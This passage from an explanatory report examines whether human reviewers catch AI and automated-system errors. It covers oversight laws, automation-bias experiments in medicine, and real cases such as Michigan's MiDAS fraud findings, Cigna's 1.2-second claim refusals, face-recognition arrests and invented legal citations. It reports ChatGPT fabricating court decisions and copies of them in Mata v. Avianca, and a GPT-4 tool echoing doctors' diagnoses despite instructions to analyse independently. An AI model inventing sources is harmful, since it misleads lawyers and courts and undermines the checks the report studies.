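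Volokh replies that only the output matters. Kieffaber (2026) goes further in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, arguing that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute, ought to welcome machine judges. He imagines a country whose official language model decides cases and can advise people beforehand.

Suppose two people receive the same correct sentence for the same crime, one from a judge and the other from a program. On Volokh's view neither has a complaint, while on Ebrahimi Afrouzi's something is wrong with the program's sentence. Their disagreement can't be settled by measuring accuracy. But real choices rarely involve identical results, and if the human court would wrongly jail more people, those people have a complaint too. Anyone who doesn't treat the ban on delegation as absolute has to weigh that complaint against the objection to being sentenced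 by a program.

Public opinion may partly settle in practice whether humans keep making these decisions. Volokh concedes that people's refusal to accept machine judges as legitimate, even if irrational, may be reason enough not to appoint them. Shany (2023) examines how new human rights have gained recognition and lists broad political support among the usual justifications, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Such support can fade, and The Regulatory Review suggests that people may one day demand decisions by AI.

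### What the law requires of the reviewer

Existing laws serve several of these purposes at once, and they ask different things of the reviewer.

| Law | When a person must be involved | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, unless an exception applies | Consider all the relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the decision |
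| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and be able to override or stop it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | On request, after a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement | Intervene, after the person has had a chance to make representations and contest the result |
| California's SB 1120 | Before a health insurer denies, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | Be a licensed clinician competent in the issue, and consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation |
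| Arizona's HB 2175 | Before a health insurer denies a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary | Be a medical director who reviews the case individually and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. The requirements in the table come from official guidelines, which don't count token involvement as human involvement. Huq points out that the GDPR leaves unclear whether a meaningful review must reconsider the merits or only check that the process ran properly.

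The *SCHUFA* ruling of 2023 closed a gap in this protection by treating a credit score as an automated decision. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court rejected that argument for cases where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Without the ruling, the agency could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could have said that a member of staff made it.

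Article 14 of the AI Act is broader but does not require anyone to review every output. Instead, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, says most global companies must comply by December 2027. She complains that nobody has said exactly how to do so, or who the overseer should be.

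Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that Article 14 puts too much weight on the relationship between one person and one system. An overseer also needs colleagues to consult and developers who will answer questions, and software that always sounds certain may discourage people from asking for a second opinion.

Unlike European law, the British law generally permits fully automated decisions as long as the safeguards are in place, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People in Britain are therefore more likely to have a human review their case only after the decision, and only if they ask.

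The American insurance laws apply to refusals, so software can still approve treatment on its own. Texas goes further than California and Arizona by barring automated systems from making an adverse decision even in part. Requiring human review only for refusals is easy to defend, though Huq criticises one-sided review for distributing errors unevenly. A wrongful refusal can damage a patient's health, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, which it already has every reason to protect. In criminal cases, Huq notes that Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

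None of the laws in the table sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, which leaves room for nominal review.

No treaty yet specifically requires a person to approve each military attack. Huq's practical reason for requiring approval is that removing people makes each strike cheaper, so armies may carry out more strikes, however accurate each one is. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and the governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding.

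## Do checkers catch the machine's mistakes?

Most of these laws rest on the assumption that a competent person with enough authority will notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers can test this by showing people a machine's answers, some of them wrong, and counting how many errors they correct and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. The results are mostly discouraging when, as is usual, the machine suggests an answer and a person accepts or changes it.

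### Over a hundred experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks varied widely, so the researchers divided each difference in performance by the spread of scores. On the resulting scale, 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

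On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. A hospital that must keep a doctor would therefore gain from adding the software, but a hospital that could use either one alone would get worse results from combining them than from choosing the better one.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that varied the task but kept the same design and an AI accuracy of 73%. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every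 answer it gave.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, checking works best on tasks where the machine is weak, and nobody proposes removing the person from those.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions and gained 0.19 on creating content, though the gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 could also be due to chance, so they are weak evidence about whether dividing the work helps.

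Results varied greatly between experiments. Many participants were students or online workers, and the experiments predate today's models. A hospital can't use an average that includes hotel-review tasks to predict how its radiologists will behave, so experiments on professionals matter more here.

### Automation bias in mammography

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

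*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of wrong suggestions on 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating each time. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The published results give a catch rate and a false override rate for each group. The last column shows the machine error rate above which these readers would improve on the machine, calculated with the formula from the first section.

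| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was wrong (catch rate) | Wrong when the suggestion was right (false override rate) | Checking helps if the machine's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

Experience more than doubled the catch rate, but even the very experienced readers missed over half of the wrong suggestions. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the main part of the test, they would have gotten about 29% of ratings wrong, barely better than the machine.

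The thresholds probably make checking look worse than it is. A rating one step away from the correct one counts as an error even if the woman would have had the same follow-up. The study had no unaided readings for comparison, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate whatever the system suggested. It may also be reasonable to trust a system after it has given ten correct answers out of ten.

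In a British experiment, ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*). In 14 cases, the AI had missed a cancer. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI.

False alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 21% when working alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images the AI had marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when working alone, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps the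 readers took the low scores as reassurance.

Both results may instead have come from readers becoming less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the rounds does not rule this out. Eye tracking gives some support to automation bias. Readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second in the missed cancers when they had the AI, but the drop was small, from 0.47 to 0.44.

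Software can cause these mistakes and still help overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software marks the right area, but it leaves less time to find a tumour elsewhere.

Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. If using it cuts readers' sensitivity on the missed ones from 71% to 39%, they find about three fewer of those cancers. If the marks raise their sensitivity on the other 90 by four percentage points, they find three to four more. A trial that reports only overall accuracy will show the slight net gain but not that readers have become worse at catching the software's mistakes.

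### When the machine breaks down

A checker may also need to notice that a system has stopped working properly, for example after a change of equipment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Their 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors) classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that was supposedly 96% accurate.

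In fact, the researchers had edited the advice by hand. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

When the AI was 90% accurate, the participants checking it were 81% accurate, so their checking nearly doubled the error rate. When the AI was less accurate, they did better than it did, but worse than participants who worked without it. When all of its advice was wrong, they were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

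Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported on their own that the system had become less reliable. Even when asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed the decline. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's advice. These first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but participants became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's stated accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

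This was a laboratory test, the decline was very steep, and the participants could not examine the patient. A real fault might be easier to spot, because other clues would contradict the software, or harder, because it affected only a few patients. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers also monitor the system as a whole.

### Faster but no more accurate

Prof. Valmed is a language model certified for medical use in the EU, and its makers describe it as a copilot for doctors. The ALLIANCE trial tested it with 82 physicians at seven hospitals in Germany and Norway, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned half to use the software and half to use their normal resources. All the physicians tried to diagnose the same three cases of rare rheumatic disease.

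| | With Prof. Valmed | With normal resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first choice before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first choice afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures for accuracy before any help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the group with the software took less than half as long.

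The software alone also got 33.3% right. The totals would match if physicians simply adopted the software's first choice, but a match doesn't prove that they did. Johannes Knitza and colleagues reported signs of substantial over-reliance in an exploratory analysis. The physicians' average confidence after using the software was 57%, far above their accuracy.

Reaching the same accuracy in half the time benefits a busy clinic, but it does not show that the physicians added anything by checking. The study used only three cases, so the result may depend heavily on which diseases the researchers picked. Only about a quarter of the participants specialised in rheumatology, and specialists might have caught more of the software's mistakes.

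### Rare errors and fading skills

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be in a system that a hospital has adopted. In the mammogram studies, the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases and 28 of 60, and the heart-sound system was wrong at least 10% of the time. Someone who checks 100 outputs a day from a machine that is wrong 0.1% of the time will encounter about two errors a month.

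People find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overstate how often checkers catch mistakes in everyday use.

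The checker in the first section's example more than doubled the errors of a machine that was wrong 1% of the time, mostly by overriding right answers. Suppose that after a few months of almost flawless outputs, the same checker catches only 20% of errors but also overrides only 0.2% of right answers. Over 10,000 decisions, the checker misses 80 errors and adds about 20, for a total of about 100, the same as the machine alone. Checking less attentively may therefore do less damage, but the review has become a formality that still costs money.

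Relying on automation for a long time can also weaken the skills needed to check it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less its operator practises, but the operator still has to take over when something goes wrong. The crew of Air France flight 447 faced this problem when the autopilot disconnected.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced AI software that highlights possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Sánchez reports. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload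 may have contributed to the fall.

The software might still be worthwhile if it found enough extra growths when switched on. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, randomised trials suggested that it would, but more recent studies of everyday use have raised doubts.

AI may affect beginners differently from experts. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. The study used past records and covered only six doctors, but it is a reason not to assume that practice with AI always weakens skill. Trainees may learn to recognise growths by seeing the software mark them, while experts who can already recognise growths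 may just look less carefully.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

In the heart-sound trial, making people commit to an answer before they saw the machine's did not improve overall accuracy. When all the advice was wrong, participants who had decided first ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the advice first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

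In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and tested both orders, with either the doctor or the AI analysing the case first. The doctors worked on written cases, and graders scored their diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed a case, the AI compared their answers and criticised both.

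Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, because the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

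When the doctor decided first, the doctor's answer also influenced the AI. The AI received that answer with the case, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who saw the AI repeat all three diagnoses might take this as confirmation, when the AI may only have copied them. Software meant to give a second opinion should therefore analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

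Deciding first may still help doctors keep their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, but neither trial ran long enough to find out.

### Explanations, feedback and planted errors

Explanations are supposed to help a checker see why the machine reached its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither giving explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. A wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation, and checkers have little chance to discover this if they never learn which answers were wrong.

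Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the plausible range for that figure included zero.

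None of the experiments randomly assigned who got feedback, so something else about the studies might explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to provide in some fields. A doctor who suspects a heart murmur can order an ultrasound scan and soon learn whether it was real, but a radiologist who misses a tumour may not hear about it for years. Even when feedback is available, it may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

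Specific information about the machine's record may help checkers more than a general accuracy figure. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Showing how the AI had done on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when it was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. A system that is right 96% of the time overall may be right only 70% of the time for patients with a pacemaker, and a doctor who knows this can check those patients' results more carefully.

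Planted errors are meant to keep checkers vigilant. A manager adds outputs known to be wrong to the checker's work and removes them before they take effect. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time, the manager can plant enough errors that the checker sees five in every 100 outputs instead of one. The manager also learns what share of the planted errors the checker catches and can give feedback immediately.

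None of the experiments above tested whether planting errors makes people better checkers. The heart-sound trial suggests that planting them without telling the checker afterwards would achieve little, since most participants did not notice even when all the advice was wrong. Checkers who expect planted errors may also override more right answers. If planting raised the false override rate from 2% to 3%, it would add 99 errors per 10,000 decisions for the machine that is wrong 1% of the time, almost as many as the 100 the machine makes. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, so they cannot include kinds of mistake that nobody has discovered yet.

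### Combining independent answers

Another approach is to have people make their own decisions instead of judging the machine's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles it. So at least one person has independently reached every final decision.

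Suppose the people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. There are three ways to reach the right answer:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.680
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.096
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.136

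These add up to 0.912, so the final answer is right 91.2% of the time, more often than the person or the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 29% of cases, so each case needs 1.29 human readings on average. Replacing the AI with another person of 80% accuracy would give 89.6% accuracy and need 2.32 human readings per case.

Final accuracy depends heavily on the second person, because it equals 68% plus 29% multiplied by that person's accuracy. A specialist who was right 95% of the time would raise it to 95.6%, while someone tossing a coin would lower it to 82.5%, below the AI alone. It therefore makes sense to give this job to the most experienced staff, who would see fewer than a third of the cases.

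The method can also add errors when the machine is very accurate. In the example, it corrects a wrong answer from the AI when both people are right, so its catch rate is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. It overrides a right answer when both people are wrong, so its false override rate is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. By the formula from the first section, it reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than 5.9% of the time. If each person were right 90% of the time, that threshold would fall to about 1.2%.

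#### When people and machines make the same mistakes

Assuming that people and the AI make errors independently is a strong assumption, because a blurred image is hard for everyone. In the next table, the people are still right 80% of the time overall and the AI 85%, but the people are more likely to make some of the same errors as the AI.

| How often people are right when the AI is wrong | Final accuracy | Human readings per case |
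|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent errors) | 91.2% | 1.29 |
| 50% | 86.9% | 1.20 |
| 20% | 84.8% | 1.11 |

At 50%, the process loses more than two-thirds of its gain over the AI alone. At 20%, it is slightly less accurate than the AI. Fewer cases also reach the second person, because the first person and the AI more often agree on the same wrong answer. A low rate of disagreement can therefore be a bad sign. The table still assumes that the two people's errors are unrelated except for what they share with the AI's, which is optimistic when some cases are hard for everyone.

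Berger and Analytis's team tested the method on ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They paired up people who had worked without AI, applied the rule, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The method did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. A second person had to settle 22% to 49% of the cases.

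It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews. Without help, people were right only 51.1% of the time on that task, so using them to settle disagreements was little better than chance.

The data contain clear signs that people and the AI make the same errors. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time if the AI was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time if it was wrong. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, the second person would have been right about equally often in both cases.

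People who received advice behaved differently, switching to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it contradicted their first answer and was right. When their first answer was right and the AI contradicted it, they kept it 80% of the time. The independent method did better overall because it followed the AI more often, and the AI was right in 77% of cases, but it was worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

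Correct advice contradicted people in about 21% of cases, and wrong advice in about 13%. Compared with ordinary advice, the independent method therefore gained nearly eight right answers and lost about four in every 100 cases. That is a net benefit if all errors do equal harm. On these figures, ordinary advice would do less harm if following a wrong AI answer were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

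These results also show that people don't always accept whatever a machine suggests. In these datasets, people who had already formed a view were mostly too reluctant to change it. In the mammogram experiment, the danger was instead that readers overlooked a cancer the AI had not marked. A hospital that wants to prevent that has good reason to hide the AI's marks from at least one reader, even if it uses the AI for everything else.

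The comparison was a simulation, and the participants didn't know that another person might settle the case. Someone who expects a colleague to resolve disagreements may take less care, or more care to avoid being overruled. The method is also simplest for yes-or-no questions. If two doctors and an AI each suggest a different diagnosis, there is no majority, and somebody has to investigate further.

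### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would randomly assign whole teams to different arrangements, because a radiologist who has learned to rely on AI can't easily go back to working without it. One group of teams would see the AI's advice, another would judge each case independently and then combine their answers with the AI's, and a third would work without AI. The software would record its answer to every case before anyone saw the case, so researchers could estimate how it would have performed alone without letting it decide any patient's care.

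The trial would have to use the software's own errors, at their natural rate, and last long enough for people to grow bored or lose skill. Testing everyone without AI at the start and end would measure any loss of skill. Researchers would also need to establish the right answer for every case, including those that both the person and the machine had cleared, or they would miss errors that the two shared.

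Such a trial would have to be large. To estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 100 machine errors. A machine makes that many in 1,000 cases if it is wrong 10% of the time, and in 10,000 cases if it is wrong 1% of the time. If a screening program missed one cancer in ten, it would miss about 8 per 10,000 women, so researchers would need about 125,000 women in the group whose checkers they were measuring, more than took part in the whole MASAI trial. For heart sounds, where errors are more common and an ultrasound can soon show the right answer, a few hospitals could probably run the trial.

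## Human review in welfare, insurance, courts, policing and war

Lawsuits, leaks and official reviews have shown how people checked several systems in everyday use, and who eventually found the mistakes the checkers missed. Unlike in laboratory studies, nobody planted the errors or knew in advance how many there were. Two of the systems, one in Michigan and one at the insurer Cigna, followed rules that people had written, so they were not pattern-matchers. They are still good evidence about human checking, because a clerk reviewing a finding on a screen has much the same job wherever the software's rules came from.

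### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and penalise it automatically. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the program "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they didn't answer, the program recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said they had made an honest mistake.

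Fraud requires intent, which the program could not assess. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the agency could collect it from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire went to an online account she had stopped checking after her benefits ended. A year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

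| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, came from an early review of only some of the cases.

The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator was involved, which suggests that the investigators helped. But the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so they may have received stronger ones. Even with an investigator involved, the agency could not defend 44% of its findings, or about 9,900. Most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to commit fraud.

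Investigators missed so much partly because they could apply the same rules as the program. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to about $460 a week, so the person wrongly appears to have worked while claiming, whether the program or an investigator does the division.

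Weekly pay records would have exposed the error, though the agency found that employers were often slow to supply them. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

The agency's consultants had suggested that the software only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them. They also thought staff were too reluctant to find fraud and wanted to change that culture. In one plaintiff's file, the stages of the decision changed within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and were labelled "batch", which marked automatic steps. An agency witness nevertheless attributed the findings to an examiner.

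The pressure to correct the system came from a congressman, claimants who sued, and the US Department of Labor, which disallowed the averaging. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Many people didn't know about the fraud finding against them until the deadline to appeal had passed. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

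### A second per claim

Cigna's system, PxDx, compared claims with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for refusal, and a company doctor signed. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. They didn't open the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

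One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Five minutes on each would have taken roughly 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared these cases.

When Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, a doctor outside the company read the record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal refusals like this one, so most of the wrong refusals, however many there were, would never have been re-examined.

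Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was built to speed up payment of routine claims, and it denied that doctors refused claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members have since sued in California. Nobody has published the share of refusals that were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patient's policy.

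Cigna's estimates suggest why the review was so short. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor read the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, proper reviews of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings. Cigna had been paying for the test without any review, so the choice in practice was whether to pay or refuse the claims without reviewing them.

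This is the clearest case of nominal review, because nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A longer time would not prove that anyone had examined it. Other signs of nominal review are a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the system, or decisions that change status in batches at night.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call it humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, when an organisation uses a phrase such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without showing what the person does. A refusal letter with a doctor's signature can involve both nominal review, in how the case was handled, and humanwashing, in what the public is told about it.

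Wilson and colleagues sensibly recommend asking what effect the human reviewer has and what evidence there is for it. But the answer can mislead, because a careful reviewer of a nearly perfect machine would change almost nothing, and so would a reviewer who approves every output without checking. To tell them apart, an organisation would have to look at what happens when the machine is wrong.

### Look-alikes

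Face-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces. Many police departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead, so officers are supposed to find other evidence before seeking an arrest. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, list 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the people arrested. By June 2026 the count was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). These counts include only publicly known cases, and an error rate can't be calculated from them without the number of searches.

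Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland when police there obtained warrants for her arrest over bank fraud. A bank investigator had emailed a security-camera picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on it ran the picture through face-recognition software. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case, so a single software match began to look like confirmation from another police force.

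Detectives compared the photographs and thought they looked alike. They didn't check whether she could have been in Maryland, though she had posted on social media from Oklahoma. She spent six months in jail. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a Tennessee woman who also spent six months in jail after a false match. In her lawsuit, she alleges that police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence either.

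Comparing the two photographs is a weak check because the software has already selected for resemblance. In an invented example, half of 200 leads name the right person. An officer sees a likeness in 95 of the 100 correct leads, but also in 80 of the 100 wrong ones, so the leads that pass this check are right 54% of the time, up from 50%. If the officer instead finds out where each person was that day, and this rules out 70 of the wrong leads and none of the correct ones, the remaining leads are right 77% of the time. The second check helps more because it relies on a fact the software didn't use.

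A line-up has the same weakness as the photograph comparison. A witness will tend to pick the look-alike if the other people in the line-up look less like the culprit. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. In other wrongful arrests, police overlooked obvious differences. One man was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and one woman was eight months pregnant.

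A judge who signs an arrest warrant is another human check, but relies on what the police choose to report. In Robert Dillon's case in Florida, the ACLU says police did not tell the court that a restaurant employee had described the suspect as a regular customer. Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of licence-plate cameras had found no sign of his car nearby.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue the detective whose investigation led to his arrest over a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that an uncorroborated AI conclusion cannot justify an arrest. The judge also saw good reason to think nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether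 he is liable. His department already had a policy that a face recognition match was only a lead.

Since settling a lawsuit over an earlier wrongful arrest, Detroit has barred its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar law. Such a rule is more useful than telling officers to be careful, because it stops them from counting the line-up as independent evidence.

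### Court cases that never existed

Lawyers who use language models for research are responsible for reading what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The court fined them and their firm $5,000.

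The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think the total is very high.

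Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally covers only cases where a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It therefore counts errors that the person filing missed and somebody else caught, but not those that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing.

Courts have an advantage over Cigna's process because an opposing lawyer is paid to find faults in a brief. The lawyer who files the brief also has a reason to check it, since errors can lead to a fine or public embarrassment. But that lawyer may still skip the check to meet a fixed deadline, because those penalties are uncertain.

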